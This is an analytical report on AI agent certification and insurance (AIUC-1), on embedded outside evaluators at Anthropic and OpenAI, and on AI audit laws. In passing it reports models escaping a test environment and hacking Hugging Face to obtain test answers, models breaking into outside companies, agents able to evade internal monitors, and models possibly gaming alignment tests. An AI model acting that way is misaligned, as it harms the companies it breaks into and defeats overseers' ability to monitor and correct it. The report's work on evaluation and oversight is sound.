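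The help does seem to make agents safer. AIUC co-founder Rune Kvist said in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that agents fail up to 25% of the time against some kinds of attack in the first round, and that fixes often cut failure rates by 90%. The podcast's host has invested in AIUC. But after a company fixes its agent's known weaknesses, the agent will do better against similar attacks than against new ones. The host mentioned research in which human attackers who could adapt got past essentially every defence. Kvist answered that AIUC adds new attacks each quarter, and that when to stop testing is a judgement about cost and confidence.

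ElevenLabs' agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 categories, an average of about 417 per category. An agent that passed all 417 tests in a category could still have a true failure rate of about 0.7% on tests of that kind. Limebear doesn't say how many tests the agents failed.

By November 2026 the certificate holders included ElevenLabs, the audit software company Fieldguide (2026) and KPMG's US firm. Bramwell (2026) reported in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* that the accounting software company BlackLine joined them that month. A buyer can't tell from the company's name on a certificate which of its products passed. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor chooses what to certify, including the tools and data involved. A buyer should therefore ask which agent, model version and tools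 the audit covered.

### Who pays and what the policy covers

The company that builds the agent chooses its auditor and pays AIUC, typically a five- or six-figure sum each year. This issuer-pays model creates the same incentive to be lenient that bond raters have, although the buyers who ask for the report also have some influence. AIUC's consortium of security executives includes people from large companies that buy AI agents.

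Insurance is sold separately from the certificate. ElevenLabs' policy covers financial losses from hallucinations (false statements by the agent) and data leaks, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). AIUC offers policies for losses of up to $50 million and claims that "the world's most trusted insurers" back them. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* repeats that claim without naming the insurers. A statement from one of these insurers about how much the certificate affects the price of a policy would be better evidence than AIUC's description.

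Dattani said in November 2025 that AIUC would become a managing general agent, a firm that designs and sells policies for other insurers. Those insurers would pay the claims and would pay AIUC according to the profit on the policies, so AIUC would earn little or nothing after large losses.

Other insurers are trying to avoid AI risk. S&P Global reported in February 2026, citing the Financial Times, that American International Group, W. R. Berkley and Great American have asked regulators to let them limit their liability for claims involving AI systems such as chatbots. AI claims can be very large. Anthropic, for example, agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case brought by authors. But the insurer CFC has added explicit AI cover to its intellectual property policy. *CFC adds affirmative AI cover to its IP policy* (Recamara, 2026) describes this as the latest step in a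 rollout that CFC announced in June.

Many older policies don't mention AI, so insurers may be carrying a risk they never priced. They could be adding exclusions for that reason, even if AI is insurable. Kvist expects AI cover to become a separate product, as cyber insurance did. The exclusions would then bring AIUC customers, but they also suggest that some experienced insurers doubt they can price these risks within an ordinary policy.

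### The argument for making the insurer the judge

Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, makes the fullest case for using insurers as raters. Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston and a fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, opposes proposals for developers to choose and pay licensed private verifiers. He would require developers to buy liability insurance instead. The argument runs roughly like this:

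1. An insurer pays when a developer it covers causes harm.
2. An insurer that underestimates the risk charges too little and loses money.
3. Insurers therefore want accurate assessments, and they can hire the experts to make them.
4. The harm that insurers pay for is the harm that everyone else is worried about.
5. Other people can therefore rely on an insurer's judgement of safety.

Mandel cited the product certifier UL in defence of issuer-pays, but Weil draws a different lesson from its history. Fire insurers backed UL in 1894 because they were paying for buildings that burned down, and UL earned its authority while it answered to them. Manufacturers can safely pay for the tests today, he argues, because a product's buyers are usually the people it could hurt. An AI model can harm people who never bought it, and customers won't demand enough safety on their behalf. His modern example of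 an insurer-backed rater is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is funded by American car insurers and rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians.

Tying a safety certificate to insurance addresses the conflict of interest better than an appeal to reputation does, because an insurer is contractually obliged to pay for covered losses. Moody's didn't have to compensate investors when mortgage securities it had rated AAA failed. Whether this obligation makes the insurer's judgement reliable depends on the data and on the policy's price and terms.

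### Cheap premiums and late claims

Weil writes that an insurer loses money on claims if it charges too little and loses the client if it charges too much. But the client leaves immediately, while the claims may take years to arrive. If an AI agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a $50 million loss, an insurer would need a premium of $500,000 just to cover its expected claims. A competitor charging $300,000 would have a 95% chance of getting through five years without a claim, and would look like the better business until one arrived.

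AIUC would have less to lose than the insurer. If it received a fifth of the profit on that underpriced policy, it would earn $60,000 in a good year and nothing in a bad one, or $59,400 a year on average, while the insurer would lose an average of about $259,000 a year. Kvist answers that insurers would stop working with AIUC after large losses, putting it out of business. Losing future business is a real penalty, but the same threat was supposed to keep the bond raters honest.

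An insurer with many policies should discover its mistake sooner. With 100 policies like this one and independent losses, the chance of no claims in three years is only 5%. But AI losses may not be independent, because many agents run on the same few models. Certified agents can also share a platform. Companies that build on ElevenLabs' platform start with up to 75% of the AIUC-1 requirements already met, but one flaw in the platform could affect many of them. The insurer might see no claims for years and then dozens at once, much as senior mortgage tranches looked safe until house prices fell everywhere.

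### Pricing without claims data

Insurers have few AI claims to learn from. Dattani said a product based on past losses would be suited to the time before large language models. He added that companies often absorb small losses without telling an insurer. AIUC therefore gives insurers its test results in place of claims data, on the theory that insurers know how to estimate the cost of a data leak once they know how often an agent leaks data.

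Safety tests supply only part of an insurer's estimate of expected loss, which is the number of attempted attacks, times the share that succeed, times the cost of each success. If 2% of attacks succeed and each success costs $10,000, then 100 attacks a year would cost $20,000 and 10,000 attacks would cost $2 million. The test result is 2% in both cases. The insurer has to get the number of attacks from real use, and that number could change as soon as criminals find an agent worth attacking.

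AIUC has also suggested policies that pay a fixed sum whenever an agent demonstrably departs from its intended behaviour. Claims under these policies would be settled faster than lawsuits and could produce useful data fairly soon.

Weil replies that insurers don't need precise probabilities. They covered satellites before there was any record of satellite losses, and nuclear reactors before one had melted down. Where they are unsure, they charge more, which rewards developers for being easier to examine. The satellite and reactor examples show that insurers can sell cover for a new risk, but not that their early prices were accurate. A large surcharge for uncertainty can also hide the difference between a safe agent and a dangerous one. Buyers would usually see the certificate, not the premium, though Weil's proposal to make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for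 false ones would help with this.

### A $50 million limit and a $10 billion loss

A policy limit caps what the insurer pays, so the policy gives the insurer no financial reason to prevent losses above that limit. The table is based on a single hypothetical policy that covers all harm up to $50 million.

| Loss | Insurer pays | Insurer's share |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $10 million | 100% |
| $50 million | $50 million | 100% |
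| $200 million | $50 million | 25% |
| $1 billion | $50 million | 5% |
| $10 billion | $50 million | 0.5% |

If the $10 billion loss has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the expected harm is $10 million a year, but the insurer's expected claim is only $50,000. A safeguard that halved the risk would reduce the expected harm by $5 million a year and the insurer's expected claim by $25,000. If the safeguard cost $100,000, an insurer considering only its own claims wouldn't pay for it or require it.

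Exclusions have the same effect for harms of any size, because an insurer saves nothing by preventing a harm it doesn't cover. AIUC-1 addresses catastrophic misuse, but a company need only "implement or document guardrails" to meet that part of the standard, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*. Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some of the standard's safety and society controls. Kvist said that societal harms were the most controversial part of the standard, because any one customer may not care much about them. A buyer can't be sure that the insurer has examined societal harms as carefully as data leaks.

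Weil accepts most of this. He writes that for extreme risks, an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor, because the loss would be more than the insurer could pay. Levine (2025) notes in *AI Insurance Is Expensive* that if AI wiped out humanity, there would be nobody left to sue. Weil would keep public oversight of such risks. He also suggests that developers share the cost of a catastrophe that any of them causes, as American nuclear operators do, and that courts award punitive damages after near misses.

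He also argues that precautions against ordinary losses, such as better security and closer monitoring of agents, reduce the risk of catastrophe. That is probably right for an agent that escapes its controls. The argument is less convincing for biological weapons, because an insurer worried about false refund promises has no particular reason to check whether an agent will help make a virus.

### Pricing risk and reducing it

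An insurer can make money without making anyone safer. If it sets premiums 10% above expected claims, it earns $100,000 when those claims are $1 million and $200,000 when they are $2 million. Once it has set the premium, it gains from preventing losses that year. But if competitors then offer the safer customer a lower price, it may not keep that gain for long.

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent, but its record is hard to interpret. When ransomware claims surged around 2020, insurers raised their prices and began to require protections such as two-step login, which probably made some customers safer. But insurers also turned away applicants with weak security, which reduces insurers' losses and leaves those companies as vulnerable as before. A fall in claims could therefore reflect safer customers, stricter selection, or both. Marsh McLennan's finding about breach drills shows that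 insurance data can identify promising precautions, but not that buying insurance leads companies to adopt them. A better test would compare similar companies with and without insurance over time and count all their breaches, including those no policy paid for.

Weil's older examples have a similar weakness. Insurers inspected boilers and made aviation cover depend on airworthiness and pilots' qualifications, but he gives no estimate of how many accidents this prevented. He also cautions that, besides bearing risk, insurers need enough capital to pay claims, and customers need to bear part of each loss so that they stay careful.

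### One company in several roles

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and arranges the insurance. Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. Some of AIUC's customers, including ElevenLabs, also helped develop the standard; ElevenLabs contributed to the requirements for voice agents. These customers know the technology, but they also benefit from requirements they can easily meet.

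The founders respond that insurance gives AIUC the "skin in the game" that Moody's lacked. They also say that their consortium and outside researchers keep AIUC-1 up to date.

This defence is reasonable when AIUC has arranged a policy that covers the harm in question for the agent it certifies. It doesn't work for a certificate without a policy. Dattani himself said that almost every valuable use of AI needs outside testing, but only some need insurance. If an uninsured agent fails, AIUC keeps its fee and pays nothing, like any other rater paid by the company it rates. Even when the agent is insured, most of the money at risk belongs to other companies.

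One company could combine these roles if the insurers with the most to lose controlled the standard, or if an independent body accredited the auditors and had the final say on certificates. AIUC took a possible step towards outside authority in October 2026, when it partnered with the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, on an assurance certification (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The AICPA already governs SOC 2, a widely used report on companies' security controls, but its members sell audits, so it has an interest in the market's growth. A simpler improvement would be for each certificate to state whether the agent is insured, by whom, up to what limit and with which exclusions.

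## Evaluators admitted by developers and the laws on AI audits

Evaluators need a developer's consent to test an unreleased model or read internal records, because no American law yet gives a private evaluator the right to do either. In 2026 some developers offered much more generous terms. Evaluators' publications since then are the best evidence so far on whether a rater will report bad news about a developer whose consent it needs.

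### The terms of access in 2025

For its Winter 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute compared how developers dealt with outside evaluators. Much of its information came from the developers themselves.

| Developer | Evaluators it named | What evaluators could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Their findings, after company review and possible redaction |
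| OpenAI | Nine, including METR, SecureBio and Gray Swan | Tests of released models freely, but earlier work only with approval |
| Google DeepMind | None | Google DeepMind's own staff wrote the reports |
| xAI | None | Their findings, after company review and possible redaction |
| Z.ai | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | Their findings, freely, once the model was out |

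The institute found no mention of outside testing at Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

OpenAI also gave evaluators no more than three weeks of continuous access before a release, and Google DeepMind no more than five. OpenAI's outside tests finished after many of its staff had started using the model, too late to catch a danger that arose inside the company. OpenAI had the final say over which findings went into its system card, its version of a model card.

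Early in 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI went further in a pilot with METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous abilities in AI. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions apart from the redactions it notes. However, the pilot was voluntary and lasted only one month.

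### The commitments of September and October 2026

Two disclosures in July made voluntary access look inadequate. OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the test's answers. Anthropic then searched its records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier without anyone noticing. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) point out in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public learned of these break-ins only because the companies chose to disclose them.

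In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the developer kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors. It also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

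On 18 September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will attack models, test their safeguards and assess whether they behave as intended. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic concedes in the announcement that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

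On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR the same kind of access. It is also working with SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff have company equipment, desks and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only within categories agreed beforehand, but it decides which passages fall into them.

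OpenAI is also expanding its work with outside evaluators, according to the NPR report *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026). In one project, an employee of METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to evade the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. OpenAI has published a voluntary incident-reporting plan that would bring in outside auditors for complicated cases.

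Developers make a real concession when they give up the power to veto reviews. Suppose an evaluator reviews 100 safety reports and finds 20 of them badly flawed. If developers veto half of the unfavorable reviews, the public sees 90 reviews, only 10 (11%) of them unfavorable, and cannot tell how many are missing. Without a veto, all 20 appear, though redactions can still make them much less informative.

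Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The two are most alike in their daily work, but bank examiners have legal powers, and a bank that dislikes their findings can't remove them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke, has too few staff for the job, and is too close to the company. METR's staff can find and publicise a broken promise, which may embarrass Anthropic into keeping the next one, but they can't fine the company or stop a release.

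### A nonprofit and a consultancy

METR and Accenture will do similar work under very different incentives.

| Question | METR | Accenture |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Donors | Anthropic |
| Who chose it? | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| What can it see and publish? | Nearly what Anthropic's risk assessors see; no veto, some redaction | Access comparable to an employee's; no settled reporting standard |
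| What other interests does it have? | Friends, former colleagues and shared offices in the industry | Uses Anthropic's products and helps clients adopt AI |
| What could it lose by being wrong? | Most of its reputation | Some reputation, in a much larger business |

METR takes no money from leading developers. It announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to its list of updates, so it could keep operating for a while if it lost a developer's goodwill. But its most important work depends on access from developers, who also give it free use of their models. An evaluator that wants to keep its access has a reason to be polite to developers even if they don't pay it.

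Accenture's position is harder to defend. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says evaluators need to be independent, which includes having no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Accenture has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly. Anthropic says that a pooled fund or a government should pay instead, but neither kind of funding exists yet. It aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators.

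A limit on the share of income from one client would do little here. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture in fees, that would average $200 million a year, or 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of around $70 billion, far below the 10% or 15% that worries other professions. But the evaluators work for Accenture's unit Faculty, and Anthropic could easily be one of Faculty's largest clients. A useful limit would apply to the unit that does the work as well as to its parent company.

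Accenture does have advantages. It knows how large companies use AI, it can hire more people than a nonprofit can, and it could survive losing any single contract. Its own staff and clients use Anthropic's models, so it also has some reason to want the models to work safely and to find their faults, though not necessarily to publish those faults.

Critics of METR focus on personal ties. Curi (2026) reported in the Axios article *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee also left to work at METR. Some evaluators, including people at METR, have drawn criticism for links to effective altruism, a philanthropic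 movement in which concern about AI catastrophe is common.

METR replied that it takes no funding from the leading developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials add that the research community is small and that developers' former employees are well qualified to test models. The timing eases concerns about the finished investigation but not about future ones into OpenAI. The point about expertise is fair, but an accountant who had spent years at the company being audited would also be well qualified and would still have to stand aside.

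METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges credits METR for its candour but thinks accountants' independence rules would probably force it to withdraw from work on Anthropic. Readers can use the disclosure to discount a favourable finding, but they can't tell from it by how much. METR could do more by keeping people with close ties to a developer off the team assessing that developer.

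### Does an admitted evaluator publish bad news?

METR had criticised Anthropic before the new terms began. In March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. In May METR (2026) reviewed the company's report on the risks of automating AI research and judged that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, its wording and people's tendency to answer such surveys inaccurately.

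The October review is a better test because it dealt with a possible catastrophe. Anthropic's second risk report, published in August, covered February to July 2026. In it, the company raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend) from "very low" to "low", according to a security blog's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

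In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable of causing a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

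This is bad news, even though the headline conclusion matches Anthropic's. A model that is safe because of strong safeguards may stay safe as it improves, but one that is safe because it is weak will become less safe with every upgrade. A simple "low risk" rating would not have shown which of these reasons applied.

Jurkovic and colleagues wrote the review under the old terms, so Anthropic could have vetoed it or removed any part. It did neither, and its comments led only to small changes in wording and method. But the reviewers worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

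The first results of METR's deeper access appeared on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes one of the differences that METR's access revealed. Anthropic had told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two, considered it more likely too high than too low, and added that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than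 "less than two".

Unlike the false reporting in Gujarat, the public statement was compatible with the private estimate. But a reader could reasonably have taken "not yet" to mean a speed-up of 1.3 or 1.5. Whether the speed-up is 1.97 or 2.03 makes almost no difference to the danger, and the uncertainty in the estimate is surely larger than that gap. Anthropic's wording made an estimate close to the threshold look safely below it, and correcting that impression required an evaluator with the private figures.

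The same access produced a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), with much less of its evidence made public. The evaluators state that they could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. It said it wanted to remove confidential details that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

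Anthropic removed nothing from the October review, which it had the power to veto, but removed a great deal from the November assessment, over which it had no veto. The most likely explanation is that METR had seen far more the second time, including secrets that a lightweight review would never have covered. Anthropic's reason is also plausible, since helping competitors train stronger models faster could be dangerous. But Anthropic also had commercial reasons for secrecy, and by late October it had filed to sell shares to the public. Outsiders can't tell how much of the redaction was for safety and how much was for business, because Anthropic applies the redaction categories itself. An independent referee who could read the full text and rule on disputed passages would deal with most of this problem.

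Preparing to share records with an outside evaluator led Anthropic to find a break-in that its own search had missed. After the July disclosures, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work for break-ins and found three. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it found a fourth in a set that the first search had overlooked. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

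The inspection of OpenAI's monitoring also led to public criticism. In October 2026, METR reported in "Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems" that an agent could have avoided the monitor in several ways. When the work began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring any of its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. The same month, OpenAI announced in "How we detect frontier model misalignment" that it now monitors every such run for its most capable models.

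These cases are better evidence of METR's independence than its funding is. But they involve only one evaluator and two developers, and a company with more to hide would be less likely to invite METR in. METR has also not yet faced the hardest case, which is having to announce that a model about to be released is too dangerous. A developer that had tolerated criticism of its reasoning for years might still end the arrangement over such an announcement.

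Admitting evaluators also creates risks for the developer. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests that the same outside partner had built, where a configuration error connected the models to the internet. Attackers stole a METR key that gave access to public models, and they later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Developers can use such risks as an excuse to refuse access, but the risks are also a good reason to hold evaluators to strict security rules.

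### Whether the science is ready

An honest evaluator with full access can still be wrong if nobody knows how to measure the risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science isn't yet advanced enough to justify talk of "verifying" and "auditing". A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with established rules, but AI developers don't make standard claims about the risk of losing control of a model, and there are no settled methods for measuring it. Developers report alignment test scores, but training may just have taught the models to do well on those tests.

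This is again a problem of construct validity, which employee-like access only partly solves. An evaluator who can inspect the training process may be able to tell whether a model learned the test, but still has no record of later harm to check the result against. In its reviews, METR handles this honestly by giving a best guess and the reasons for it instead of a grade. But if the reasons are redacted, the reader gets little more than an expert's opinion, which is why Cotra wants the evidence itself to be public.

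Routine testing has more practical problems. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's chief policy officer, has said that evaluators' methods are too inconsistent to compare easily, and that repeating a test may require access to the model's weights. Results also depend on the software around the model, which, if good, can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. Eric Syphard, who leads AI at Booz Allen, a contractor that evaluates AI for clients, complains that many tests ignore how much a model's answers vary and how often it writes code with security holes.

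### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose a way to show readers how much checking lies behind an audit. They define four AI Assurance Levels.

| Level | What the auditor can conclude | How close it is |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly how a particular system behaves, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | More about risks across the company, with more private information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
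| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company hasn't deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

METR's work inside Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1, because its staff can use internal tools and compare private documents with public ones. But the levels describe how sure the auditor can be, not how much the public can check. The proposal deals with this by letting companies publish a redacted report while their boards, and in some cases regulators, receive the full one. A regulator who had read METR's full assessment could at least judge whether Anthropic's redactions were reasonable.

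Each finding would come with the conditions under which it holds and would lapse automatically when those conditions changed. Under that rule, METR's October conclusion would have expired as soon as Anthropic's models became capable enough to invalidate the main reason for it.

The proposal's independence rules include full disclosure of financial relationships and standard contract terms, so that a developer can't shop for an auditor willing to accept worse ones. People would also have to wait before moving between developers and auditors. The proposal also restricts experts with equity and identifies income from one client as a concern. Waiting periods would answer part of the criticism that Axios reported, but they would make it harder to expand the supply of auditors quickly, which is another of the proposal's aims, because many qualified people already work for developers.

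The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, has a standard with a similar purpose, called AEF-1. It sets minimum conditions of independence, access and transparency for third-party evaluations. An evaluator that insists on the right to publish may lose work to one that doesn't, so a shared minimum is useful if all credible evaluators refuse to go below it. The standard can't stop a developer from hiring an evaluator outside the group.

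The auditors also need oversight. Brundage and colleagues recommend a nonprofit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American listed companies. The nonprofit would need government approval for its standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. If it also repeated a random share of the auditors' tests, it would provide the back-checks that Gujarat's regulator left out.

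The paper's dozens of contributors include people from METR, Apollo Research, SaferAI, UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company, all of which could gain work or influence if audits became normal. Contributors don't necessarily endorse every claim. The paper's recommendations are still quite strict about auditors, which is some reassurance that the contributors didn't write them to serve their own interests.

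### What the laws require

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026), calls it the first state law to do so. From 2028, a developer covered by the law won't be able to avoid an audit by declining to invite an auditor.

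The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in Congress, would set up licensed Independent Verification Organizations to judge whether a developer's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. Freedman and Hadfield expect the system to create a market that draws engineers, auditors and eventually insurers into the field. Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes this model. The bill hasn't become law, and Axios reported in September that few people expected quick action from Washington.

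A leaked draft bill from Anthropic used a variation of the same design. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) considered it stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. He doubted that it was better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. A federal law of that kind could cancel Illinois's audits before the first one takes place.

In the European Union, developers of general-purpose AI can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for the most serious risks, and must give the evaluators enough access, information, time and computing power. They also promise not to store or analyse the evaluators' tests without permission. A signatory can skip the outside evaluation if its model is comparable to one already shown to be safe,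 or if it can't find a suitable evaluator after reasonable efforts. The second exception is generous because qualified evaluators are scarce. The code has been available since July 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking the AI Act.

The laws differ most in who vets the evaluator:

| | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
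| Status | Law; audits start in 2028 | Proposal | In use; voluntary |
| Outside check | Annual audit | Assessment of the safety framework | Evaluation of models, with exceptions |
| Who vets the evaluator? | The law requires independence | A licensing system | The developer, using the code's criteria |

Under the EU code, the developer chooses the evaluator and supplies its resources. Illinois's auditors will face a similar conflict of interest if developers hire and pay them, as companies do with financial auditors. Requiring audits by law doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse, because a developer that only wants to comply has a reason to look for the most lenient qualified auditor.

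The FRONTIER Act would license verifiers, so that they would fear losing their licence as well as losing clients. This works only if a regulator notices bad work, which requires regular inspections and repeated tests. Licensing can also protect the licensed firms from competition, as happened when American regulators recognised very few credit rating agencies. If developers can choose among competing licensed verifiers, the most lenient may win the most business, which is why Weil prefers compulsory insurance.

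Under the AI Act, the developer remains answerable to regulators whatever an outside evaluator has concluded. California's SB 813 of 2025, an earlier design for licensed verifiers, would have given certified developers some protection in court. This would encourage developers to seek certification, but it would also make a lenient certificate legally valuable. If a certificate reduces a developer's liability, the verifier should take on some liability for careless work. Experience with bond raters suggests capping that liability at a level verifiers can insure, because they may refuse to be named if it is unlimited.

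Unlike the Gujarat trial, none of these designs assigns evaluators at random or pays them from a common fund. Pooled payment wouldn't have to wait until there are more evaluators, though random assignment might. A levy on large developers could pay for both the kind of work METR does and the kind Accenture does, and Anthropic has said it would prefer such a system to paying its evaluator directly.
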